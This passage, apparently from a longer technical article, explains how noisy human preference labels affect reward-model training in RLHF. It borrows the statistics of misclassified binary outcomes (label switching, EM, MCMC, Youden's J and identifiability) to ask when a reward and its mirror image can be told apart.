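# Identifying True Preferences from Noisy Labels Without Gold Labels: Label Switching and the Better-Than-Chance Assumption in Reward-Model Training

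## What a preference label records and what a reward model learns from it

A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers train it on thousands of preference labels, each made by a person who read two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. They then use the scores to train the language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the labels are wrong because people hurry, misread or misunderstand instructions, and usually nobody has a set of correct labels to check them against. Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models existed, when several fallible observers classified the same cases and no one knew the right answers.

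Human labels matter most where a program cannot check the response the way it can check a sum. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of judging whether a story is engaging. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

### One comparison, from prompt to reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes training a model to summarise Reddit posts. One of its comparisons illustrates the path from an annotator's choice to a reward model. The poster, a vet's assistant, says that the local fleas resist the usual treatments and that only a drug called Comfortis has worked, and asks whether it is safe. Summary A lists Comfortis among the products that fleas resist, which contradicts the post. Summary B says that nothing has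 worked and that Comfortis is no long-term solution, which is not quite right either. Suppose the annotator picks B.

The dataset now holds the post x, the two summaries and a mark beside B. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number instead of text. It scores each summary, and the difference is the reward gap, Δ = r(x, B) − r(x, A). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests, turns the gap into a probability:

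P(the annotator prefers B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A score gap of 0 gives the higher-scoring response a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 0.5 gives 62% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The gradient of this loss with respect to Δ has size 1 − σ(Δ). If the model scores B 0.5 higher than A and the annotator chooses B, the loss is 0.47 and a gradient of size 0.38 widens the gap. If the annotator clicks A by accident, the loss is 0.97 and a gradient of size 0.62 narrows the gap. A mistaken label therefore produces a larger gradient than a correct one on any pair that the model already ranks correctly.

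The flea post may never appear in the data again. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that people typically compare a given pair of responses only once, which is far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. The network has to learn features that good responses share across prompts, so one annotator's mistake also affects the scores of responses that annotator never saw.

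In the last stage the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its weight. It keeps the summaries close to the kind on which the reward model had its training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied nearly the same recipe to general requests and produced InstructGPT. No annotator takes part in this stage, and everything that people wanted reaches the language model through r. If r ranked responses backwards, the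 same procedure would train the model towards the responses that people like least.

### What the annotator prefers and what the dataset holds

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training on unreliable labels, distinguishes the annotator's true preference from the recorded choice. The true preference is the label the dataset would contain if nobody made an annotation error, and the recorded choice is the label it does contain. The accuracy of annotator k, written η_k, is the probability that the two match. Ordinary reward-model training does not include η_k, so its loss treats every recorded choice as the true preference, even when the annotator misclicked.

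The Bradley–Terry model already includes some randomness that is not error. Sun and colleagues show how it can arise when each response has a fixed true utility and each annotator's evaluation differs from it by some personal amount. If the differences between these deviations follow a logistic distribution, the probability of preferring B is exactly σ(Δ). Even an annotator who makes no labeling errors will then prefer the lower-scoring response 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5, and about once in 400 comparisons when the gap is 6. Labeling errors need not become rarer as the gap widens. An annotator with 90% accuracy reverses one label in ten at any gap.

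Asking the same person twice gives some idea of how much choices vary. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 58.6% when they had first called one response "slightly" better and 73.9% when they had called it "much" better. As Bradley–Terry predicts, stronger preferences repeated more often. But about a quarter of the strong preferences did not repeat, which is a lot for responses that the person supposedly valued very differently. This suggests that slips or changes of mind added to the variation from close calls. These estimates are rough because only ten people repeated the task.

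Annotators may also have no preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard pipeline assumes, without stating it, that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, but they object that the model cannot distinguish this person from one who has no preference or one who is reacting to the order of the responses. They grant that stable preferences probably do lie behind comparisons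 with a clear difference in quality, which is where the term "true preference" is best justified.

### Why gold labels are scarce

A gold label is a label known to be correct, against which others can be checked. A zoologist can supply one for a photograph of an animal, but a preference has no comparable fact behind it, so someone's judgment has to serve instead. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgments and measured "labeler accuracy" as agreement with themselves. Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so the standard was no more consistent than the labels it was used to check. Discussing comparisons raised agreement among researchers to about 95%, but discussion takes time, and their judgments are then no longer independent. For most of the dataset, they collected a single label per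 comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

The person who wrote a prompt is best placed to judge the response, but Ouyang and colleagues concede that their annotators could only guess what the user meant. Even users do not always give the same judgement twice, as the three-day retest found. For some prompts there may be no correct label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes labelling mistakes from cases where one user wants a detailed answer that another finds too long.

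In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), eight participants described looking over a sample of the labels, and seven described calculating agreement between annotators. Only four compared the labels with gold labels.

### How often annotators agree

Gold labels are scarce, so most datasets report agreement. Recent values range from just above the 50% expected by chance to nearly 80%. The lowest comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare only ten pairs of reports by automated research systems. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with at least three expert verdicts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *TaP* (2025), which checked 300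 samples of automatically generated preference data, is at the upper end of the range.

| Source | Material | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | Participant with participant | 56.0% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Automated research reports | Expert with expert | 58% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Responses to one's own queries | Same person, three days apart | 68.0% |
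| Lv and colleagues | Long research reports | Expert with expert | 71.4% |
| *TaP* | Generated preference data | Annotator with annotator | Nearly 80% |

The early figures fall within this range. Annotators in the summarisation project agreed with one another 72% of the time. For InstructGPT, the rate was 72.6% among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group.

Much of the spread in annotator agreement comes from the pairs being compared rather than from the annotators. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, which makes the comparisons close, and their experts agreed more on law than on the arts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators who make no labeling mistakes but whose choices vary independently would agree on only 53% of pairs with a reward gap of 0.5.

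Filtering also changes the reported agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after keeping only the three annotations that agreed best for each pair, out of up to five, and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept every annotation in two other datasets and found kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier release in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 with quality controls that included the same selection. Removing the annotator who disagrees raises agreement even if that annotator was the only one who read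 the response properly.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two annotators independently judge the same pairs of responses. Each pair has one true preference, and each annotator records it 80% of the time. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They also agree when both are wrong, because there are only two responses to choose from, so they agree on 68% of pairs in total.

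If each annotator is instead right only 20% of the time, both are right on 4% of pairs and both are wrong on 64%, so they again agree on 68%. This can happen in practice when annotators read a rating scale backwards or when a column in the data file is swapped.

If each response is equally often the better one, both annotators pick the first response on 34% of pairs, both pick the second on 34%, and they disagree on 32%, whether their accuracy is 80% or 20%. More comparisons would give more precise estimates of these percentages but would not help determine which accuracy is correct. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when no two of its values give the same distribution of observed data, so accuracy is not identifiable in this example.

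Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the constant. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, require the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero, which does not change the ranking of responses. Being unable to tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 20% is harmful, because the two imply opposite answers about which response in each pair people are likely to prefer.

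The experts in Lv and colleagues' dataset agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. If they were independent and equally accurate on every pair, that rate fits an accuracy of about 83% or about 17%. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, and their own system reached 65.68%. That ceiling would be correct if the experts always agreed on about 43% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. If they were instead 83% accurate on every pair, a model that had learned the true preferences perfectly would match the majority of three experts on 92% of pairs. If they were 17% accurate, that model would match the majority on 8%, and a model that had learned every preference in reverse would match it on 92%. Testing a reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators therefore cannot show whether it has learned the preferences in reverse.

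Statisticians call exchanging the two explanations label switching, and they usually rule one out by assuming that labels are better than chance. Both ideas come from problems in which each case belongs to one of two hidden classes. A reward model instead learns a score from comparisons, using a probabilistic formula and often only one label per pair. In this setting, do a reward r and its mirror image −r still fit the recorded choices equally well if the annotators' accuracy is unknown? If so, is assuming that labels are better than chance enough to tell which of the two is the true reward?

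## How label switching arises in a misclassified binary outcome

Two annotators who are each 80% accurate agree with each other as often as two who are each 20% accurate, so their agreement rate can't show which pair is more accurate. Medical statisticians face a version of this problem when they have only one recorded answer per person. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, analyze it for a yes/no outcome and apply their method to heart attacks. In a 2020 US health survey, 640 of the 12,731 people they studied reported having had one. Some of these answers were probably wrong, because doctors sometimes miss heart attacks or diagnose them in people who have other ailments, especially in women and younger patients. Hochstedler Webb and Wells wanted to estimate how age, smoking and exercise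 affect the true risk, but they had no correct diagnoses to compare with the answers.

### A hidden outcome and a recorded one

Let Y be the truth, 1 if the person had a heart attack and 0 if not, and let Y* be the recorded answer. The model has one equation for the truth and two for the errors, and all three use the logistic function σ that also appears in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(Y = 1 | X) = σ(β₀ + βX)

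P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, Z) = σ(a₀ + aZ)

P(Y* = 1 | Y = 0, Z) = σ(b₀ + bZ)

X stands for the predictors of the outcome (age, smoking and exercise) and Z for the predictors of error (gender and age). The equation with a gives the sensitivity, the probability that a true yes appears in the records as a yes. The equation with b gives one minus the specificity, where specificity is the probability that a true no appears as a no. Nobody observes Y, so the analyst can only compare the model with the total probability of a recorded yes:

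P(Y* = 1 | X, Z) = sensitivity × P(Y = 1 | X) + (1 − specificity) × P(Y = 0 | X)

If the error rates are the same for everyone and there is a single predictor x, this becomes the formula that Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021) study in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*:

P(recorded yes | x) = (1 − specificity) + J·σ(β₀ + βx)

The multiplier J is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for perfect records, 0 for records unrelated to the truth, and negative for records that tend to reverse it.

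If the analyst already knows the sensitivity and specificity, the formula is an ordinary regression for yes/no data with a different curve in place of σ, as *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) points out. The ambiguity appears when the analyst has to estimate the error rates and β from the same answers. A change in x moves the recorded probability by J times as much as it moves the true probability. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton described this distortion for economists in 1998, and *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* later extended their result. If recorded heart attacks become more common as x rises, J and β are either both positive or both negative.

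### Two sets of parameters with the same probabilities

The ambiguity goes further than the sign. For every set of parameters there is a switched set that gives exactly the same probability of a recorded yes at every x:

sensitivity′ = 1 − specificity

specificity′ = 1 − sensitivity

β₀′ = −β₀ and β′ = −β

To prove it, write u for β₀ + βx. In the switched set J changes sign, because J′ = (1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity) − 1 = −J. The term 1 − specificity′ equals the original sensitivity. The logistic function also satisfies σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u). Putting these into the formula gives

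P′ = (1 − specificity′) + J′·σ(−u)

= sensitivity − J·[1 − σ(u)]

= (sensitivity − J) + J·σ(u)

= (1 − specificity) + J·σ(u)

= P

The fourth line holds because sensitivity − J = 1 − specificity, by the definition of J.

Duan and colleagues explain the switch as a relabeling that replaces the hidden outcome Y with 1 − Y. If we call the people without heart attacks "class 1", every coefficient that predicts membership of class 1 changes sign. Sensitivity becomes the rate at which people without heart attacks report having had one, which was previously 1 − specificity.

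Suppose x is the number of risk factors a person has, from 0 to 4, with β₀ = −2, β = 1, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The switched set of parameters has β₀ = 2, β = −1, a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.20.

| Risk factors | True risk, original set | True risk, switched set | Recorded yes, original set | Recorded yes, switched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
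| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 71.1% | 71.1% |

For people with four risk factors, the original set gives 0.80 × 0.881 + 0.05 × 0.119. The switched set gives 0.05 × 0.119 + 0.80 × 0.881, which is the same sum in a different order. In the original set, the risk factors cause heart attacks and most people report correctly, while in the switched set the risk factors protect against heart attacks and most people report the opposite of what happened.

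Switching the labels must also exchange sensitivity and specificity, so the new sensitivity is 1 − specificity and the new specificity is 1 − sensitivity. Hochstedler Webb and Wells give this form. Duan and colleagues instead print the new sensitivity as 1 − sensitivity and the new specificity as 1 − specificity. Their version shifts every recorded probability by specificity minus sensitivity, so it is correct only when the two are equal. In this example, it would raise every recorded probability by 15 percentage points.

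The symmetry remains when error rates vary from person to person, because the same proof applies at each value of Z. The β coefficients change sign, and the a and b coefficients swap. In the heart-attack data, Hochstedler Webb and Wells estimated that about 5% of people had actually had a heart attack and that smoking raised the risk. They estimated sensitivity at 76.3% for men and 59.1% for women, and specificity at 94.4% for men and 97.1% for women. The switched estimates fit the data equally well. They imply that about 95% of people had had a heart attack, that smoking lowered the risk, and that only 5.6% of the men and 2.9% of the women who had a heart attack reported it. Basic medical knowledge is enough to reject these estimates, but that knowledge comes from outside the survey.

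### Why the likelihood has two equally high peaks

Statisticians usually fit such a model by maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the answers actually recorded. For n people its logarithm is

ℓ = Σ [ Y*ᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Y*ᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ) ]

where Pᵢ is the probability of a recorded yes for person i. The parameters enter only through Pᵢ, and the switched set leaves every Pᵢ unchanged. If the likelihood has a peak at one set of parameters, it has another of exactly the same height at the switched set.

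This is the two-class case of a general property of mixture models, in which each observation comes from one of K hidden classes. The classes can be numbered in K! ways without changing the fit, so two classes give two equivalent peaks and three give six. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) reviews the difficulties this causes when the analyst has no prior reason to treat the classes differently.

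More data cannot distinguish between the two peaks, because each new observation adds the same amount to the log-likelihood at both. For example, a respondent with four risk factors who reports a heart attack adds log 0.711, or about −0.34, at each peak. Repeated answers about each case do not help if they all share the same error rates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds the same switch in a model of repeated yes/no judgments by a language model. If those judgments are usually wrong but the analyst assumes they are usually right, the estimated share of true yes cases converges to one minus the real share. If the real share is 30%, the estimate approaches 70% as the sample grows.

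Standard errors do not reveal the second peak, because they depend only on how sharply the likelihood curves around the peak the analyst has found. The curvature is the same at the other peak, apart from the exchange of the a and b coefficients. Duan and colleagues distinguish local identifiability, which rules out equivalent parameters nearby, from global identifiability, which rules them out everywhere. A model can therefore be locally identifiable, with narrow confidence intervals, even though distant parameter values fit equally well and lead to the opposite conclusion.

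### What the EM algorithm returns

The EM algorithm fits the model by repeating two steps until the estimates converge. It first uses the current parameters to calculate the probability that each person's true answer is yes. It then refits the three equations as weighted logistic regressions, using these probabilities in place of the unknown true answers.

For a person with four risk factors who reported a heart attack, the algorithm gives a probability of about 99% that the report is true under the original parameters in the table, and about 1% under the switched parameters. Each calculation supports the parameters that produced it, because treating nearly all such reports as true leads to a high estimate of sensitivity, while treating them as false leads to a low one. Two runs that start from mirror-image parameters remain mirror images at every step and finish at opposite peaks.

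The user sees one set of estimates and an ordinary message that the algorithm has converged. The starting values determine which set appears. For maximising the likelihood directly, Hochstedler Webb and Wells suggest starting β at the estimates from an ordinary regression on the recorded answers, and choosing starting error coefficients that correspond to high sensitivity and specificity. This is sensible, but it assumes that the records are mostly right, so reaching the corresponding peak is not evidence that they are.

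The symmetry matters in the heart-attack study because the numbering of the hidden classes determines who is counted as having had a heart attack and whether smoking appears dangerous, which are the questions the study set out to answer. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) describes the symmetry as of little practical importance for EM, because the algorithm will settle on one peak anyway. That is reasonable when the classes are clusters whose numbers mean nothing, as when a biologist sorts flowers into two groups and it makes no difference which is number 1. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) goes further and restricts valid inference to properties that do not depend on the numbering, such as the total weight of the classes in some range.

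### Why averaging MCMC chains can fail

A Bayesian analyst combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for the parameters and usually explores the resulting distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In theory, a chain moves through the parameter space and visits each region in proportion to its probability. The analyst runs several chains and averages their values to get an estimate. Hochstedler Webb and Wells report that separate chains typically settle around different peaks, and that a chain generally cannot cross between them in any practical running time.

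In the risk-factor example, suppose two chains settle on the original set and two on the switched set. The average β is 0, so the risk factors appear to have no effect. The average sensitivity is 0.425 and the average specificity is 0.575, so J is zero and the records appear to carry no information. These averages contradict both peaks, where risk factors matter and the records are highly informative. They also fit the data badly, because they predict a recorded heart attack rate of 42.5% regardless of the number of risk factors.

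Betancourt's 2017 case study for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, shows this happening. Betancourt drew 1,000 numbers from a mixture of two bell curves centred at −2.75 and 2.75 and ran four chains. The pooled estimates of the centres were −1.33 and 1.47, where there were few data points. Pooling would give these values if three chains had settled at one peak and the fourth at the other. R-hat, a statistic that is close to 1 when chains agree, was about 56 for the first centre, but a single chain would have shown no sign of a problem.

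Betancourt then tried priors that strongly favoured one numbering. With 100 observations, all four chains reached the favoured peak. With 1,000, some chains still got stuck on the disfavoured peak, and R-hat stayed around 50, because the extra data had made the valley between the peaks harder to cross.

Even a sampler that visited all the peaks equally would not produce a useful average. *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2018) describes a simple way to get equal visits by renumbering the classes at random after each draw. In the misclassification model, with priors that treat the two classes alike, perfectly equal visits would give an average β of exactly zero for any dataset. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models* therefore calls posterior means of such parameters meaningless. Predictions of new observations remain valid because they are the same at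 every peak. In the heart-attack survey, chains on opposite peaks would give the same prediction of the next respondent's answer but different probabilities that the answer is true.

The usual remedy is to renumber the draws after the run. According to *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026), this doesn't guarantee that the chain has visited every peak, which is a serious problem with many classes. With two classes it hardly matters, because either peak can be computed from the other by the switch. The COMBO software, described in *COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025), corrects each EM fit and each separate chain before combining them, and keeps the set with the larger J. This fully solves the averaging problem, but whether the set with the larger J is the true one depends on the better-than-chance assumption.

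### Why one-sided errors remove the symmetry

Earlier methods avoided the switch by assuming that errors go in only one direction. Suppose specificity is perfect, so that nobody without a heart attack ever reports one. The formula reduces to

P(recorded yes | x) = sensitivity × σ(β₀ + βx)

If specificity is assumed to be perfect, the switched set would have a sensitivity of 1 − 1 = 0 and a specificity of 1 minus the original sensitivity. That specificity is below 1 unless no true heart attack is ever reported, so the assumption excludes the switched set. Assuming perfect specificity means treating every recorded yes as a gold label, and assuming perfect sensitivity means treating every recorded no as one.

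These gold labels are reliable only if the assumption holds. In one set of simulations, Hochstedler Webb and Wells generated data with a true slope of −2, a sensitivity of 92.4% and a specificity of 94.5%. Ignoring the errors gave an average slope of about −1.36. Wrongly assuming perfect sensitivity hardly improved on this, at −1.37, while wrongly assuming perfect specificity gave −1.82. EM allowing errors in both directions gave −2.01 after correcting for label switching.

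The direction of error a study allows can also determine its conclusions. In *COMBO and COMMA*, Hochstedler Webb and Wells treat passing the US bar exam as an imperfect record of whether a law student should be admitted to practise. With errors allowed in both directions, almost every student who should have been admitted passed, but so did an estimated 52.5% of white students and 43.8% of Black students who should not have been. Assuming perfect sensitivity gave similar results. Assuming perfect specificity rules out undeserved passes, so the only errors left were a few deserving students who failed, including an estimated 1.9% of deserving Black students.

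Even a correct one-sided assumption can leave a different ambiguity if the error rate depends on the same predictors as the outcome. Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, study the case in which some true yes answers are recorded as no but never the reverse. The probability of a recorded yes is then σ(γx) × σ(βx), where σ(βx) is the probability of a true yes and σ(γx) is the probability that a true yes is recorded as yes. Exchanging β and γ leaves the product unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data which coefficients describe the outcome and which describe the recording. An earlier theorem avoids this by requiring a continuous predictor that affects only the outcome or only the recording.

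Tomo and colleagues found both solutions in US survey data on self-reported diabetes, with the same log-likelihood to three decimal places. In one, age raises the risk of diabetes (a coefficient of 2.30) and makes a true case less likely to be reported (−1.25). In the other, the two coefficients are swapped, so older people appear less likely to have diabetes. Tomo and colleagues choose the solution closer to an ordinary regression on the recorded answers, here the one in which age raises the risk. They call this rule a heuristic and give priority to any outside knowledge, which is sensible because they also prove that the ordinary regression can have the wrong sign when a predictor raises the true risk but strongly lowers the chance that a true case is reported.

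## What the better-than-chance assumption settles, and what else is needed

The two solutions fit equally well, so the analyst needs another reason to choose one. Hochstedler Webb and Wells calculate Youden's J for each solution from the fitted sensitivity and specificity, each averaged over everyone in the data, and keep the solution with the larger J.

For men in the heart-attack survey, J is 0.707 in one solution and −0.707 in the other. The larger of J and −J is always the positive one, so the rule amounts to assuming that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. An analyst who follows it will never report a negative J, even for a dataset in which nearly every answer is reversed. A positive J is therefore not evidence that the records are better than chance.

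Hochstedler Webb and Wells call the assumption reasonable because it favours the solution with the higher combined rate of correct classification, but this only restates the rule. They also note that analysts of other models with hidden classes commonly use the same criterion. In their example, a stronger reason is that people usually try to answer health surveys truthfully and doctors usually try to diagnose correctly.

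### Three meanings of "better than chance"

"Better than chance" can mean that more than half of all records are right (overall accuracy is above 1/2), that more than half of the records in each class are right (sensitivity and specificity are both above 1/2), or that J is above 0.

In the first version of the Hochstedler Webb and Wells paper, from March 2023, the formal assumption is that the average probability of a correct record exceeds 0.50 for true yes cases and for true no cases separately, and the procedure checks both. The abstract and introduction use the language of overall accuracy instead, with outcomes correct at least 50% of the time or for at least 50% of observations. Slides by Hochstedler (2023) apply the 50% to outcome categories, as the formal assumption does, so Hochstedler Webb and Wells meant that sensitivity and specificity are each above 1/2.

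A later version of the paper replaced this condition with J above 0. The manual for their COMBO software also changed. Hochstedler (2023), in *Correcting Misclassified Binary Outcomes in Association Studies*, assumed that at least 50% of observations were correct, while Hochstedler Webb (2024), in the manual for version 1.2.0, assumes that sensitivity and specificity sum to at least 1.

The change fixed a problem that arises when the true sensitivity or specificity is below 1/2. In an intermediate draft, Hochstedler Webb and Wells conceded that the 50% requirement may be wrong for heart attacks, because one investigation found that ordinary clinical methods had missed as many as 80% of the cases revealed by scarring of the heart muscle. Suppose sensitivity is 0.20 and specificity is 0.95. The mirror-image solution has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.80. Neither solution has both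 rates above 1/2, and the original procedure switched any solution that failed this check. It would therefore have replaced the true solution with the false one, and vice versa, so even a fit that started from sensible values and reached the right peak would have ended with the wrong answer. The J rule keeps the true solution because 0.20 + 0.95 is more than 1.

The J rule also fails in some cases. The table gives four hypothetical sets of records. Overall accuracy is the share of all records that are correct.

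| True yes cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy | J | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.70 | All |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.15 | Overall accuracy, J |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.30 | Overall accuracy only |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | J only |

If 90% of cases are truly yes, sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.10, then overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55, so most records are right, but J is −0.30. The mirror-image solution has 10% true yes cases, a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.40 and a J of 0.30. An analyst who follows the J rule will keep the mirror-image solution, report that 10% of people have the condition instead of 90%, and reverse the sign of every risk factor's effect.

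This happens because J measures whether a recorded yes is evidence for a true yes. In this example, 90% of people without the condition have a recorded yes, compared with only 60% of people with it. A recorded yes therefore lowers the probability that someone has the condition from 90% to about 86%. Overall accuracy is still above one half because nearly everyone has the condition and the record is correct for 60% of them.

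In the last row of the table, the records miss most cases of a very common condition but rarely list it when it is absent. The J rule selects the true solution here, but choosing by overall accuracy would select the wrong one. Switching the classes turns an overall accuracy of 0.45 into 0.55, just as it turns J into −J, so each rule always selects exactly one solution. When the two rules disagree, the records cannot show which is right.

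If p is the share of true yes cases, the two quantities are related by

overall accuracy − 1/2 = J/2 + (p − 1/2) × (sensitivity − specificity)

The last term causes the disagreement. It is zero when the two classes are equally common, and also when sensitivity equals specificity. If an annotator's accuracy is η whichever response is better, sensitivity and specificity both equal η, so J is 2η − 1, which is the reliability θ. All three conditions then reduce to η > 1/2. They can differ again if the annotator is more accurate when one particular response is better, for example because they tend to choose whichever comes first.

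### The same condition in econometrics

Economists had required a positive J long before. *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998), which began as a 1994 working paper, studied yes/no outcomes with unknown error rates. It used α₀ for the probability that a true no is recorded as yes and α₁ for the probability that a true yes is recorded as no, so J is 1 − α₀ − α₁. The model is the one from the risk-factor example, except that the similar curve of a probit model can replace the logistic function.

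Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* that the problem surprised people used to linear regression, where random error in the outcome makes estimates less precise but does not bias them. In a yes/no model, such error does bias the estimates, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. Hausman and colleagues showed that fitting α₀ and α₁ together with β gives consistent estimates, which approach the true values as the sample grows. The fitted α₀ and α₁ also provide a test for misclassification.

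The result needs α₀ + α₁ < 1, which is the same condition as J > 0. Hausman calls it a monotonicity condition because the recorded probability then rises whenever the true probability does. Hausman considers it weak, since it only requires that errors are not so common that "on average you cannot tell which result actually occurred". This is a good argument against α₀ + α₁ = 1, where the records carry no information, but not against sums above 1. If α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9, anyone who knows that the records are reversed can flip them and be right 90% of the time.

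Economists can sometimes check such methods against gold labels. An early version of *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* used survey answers about whether people had received food stamps, linked to administrative records of who had. It reports that estimators that allow for misclassification can improve the results, but only under certain conditions.

Some questions have the same answer in both solutions. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, ask how far high blood pressure in pregnancy explains the link between a mother's age and premature birth when the records of high blood pressure contain errors. They again assume that J is positive. In the simplest version of their model, the indirect effect of age is the change in the probability of high blood pressure with age, multiplied by the effect of high blood pressure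 on the birth. Switching the classes reverses the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. The assumption matters only for the separate effects, such as whether high blood pressure makes premature birth more likely. It does matter for a reward model, because developers need to know the direction of the reward.

### When the data determine the error rates

A positive J rules out one of two mirror-image solutions, but others may remain. Duan and colleagues study the model from the risk-factor example, where everyone has the same error rates, and assume that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1. They prove that, with one predictor x, the data determine all four unknowns (sensitivity, specificity, β₀ and β) if and only if x takes at least four distinct values and β is not zero. Ordinary logistic regression, which assumes perfect records, needs only two distinct values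 of x to identify β₀ and β, even when β is zero.

Each value of x gives one recorded probability, and so one equation. If nobody in the risk-factor example's data has more than two risk factors, there are only three equations, which cannot determine the four unknowns. The middle row of the table below shows the original parameters. The other two rows show different parameters that also have a positive J and give the same recorded rates for people with zero, one and two risk factors.

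| Sensitivity | Specificity | β₀ | β | Recorded yes, 3 risk factors | Recorded yes, 4 risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.978 | 0.970 | −2.04 | 0.85 | 62.3% | 78.5% |
| 0.800 | 0.950 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 59.8% | 71.1% |
| 0.623 | 0.920 | −2.10 | 1.33 | 55.1% | 60.2% |

Risk factors are harmful in all three sets, as the better-than-chance assumption ensures, but almost everything else differs. The true rate of heart attacks among people with two risk factors is 42% in the first row, 50% in the second and 63% in the third. The three sets belong to a continuous family, and no number of additional people with zero, one or two risk factors would narrow it down.

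Data on people with three risk factors would show which set is correct, because each set predicts a different recorded rate for them. Duan and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. They show that, within a certain range, each false-positive rate (1 − specificity) has exactly one J, β₀ and β that fit the first three values of x. As the false-positive rate rises, J falls and the predicted probability at a fourth value keeps moving in one direction, so it can match the recorded probability there at only one false-positive rate.

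Error rates that are identifiable in this sense can still be hard to estimate. The recorded rates in the first two rows differ by only 2.5 percentage points at three risk factors. Even if the analyst knew the other three recorded rates exactly, they would need more than 1,500 people with three risk factors for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Several predictors can share the work. If every combination of their values occurs, Duan and colleagues prove that the parameters are identifiable in exactly three cases:

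- one predictor has a non-zero effect and at least four values;
- two predictors have non-zero effects and at least one of them has three values;
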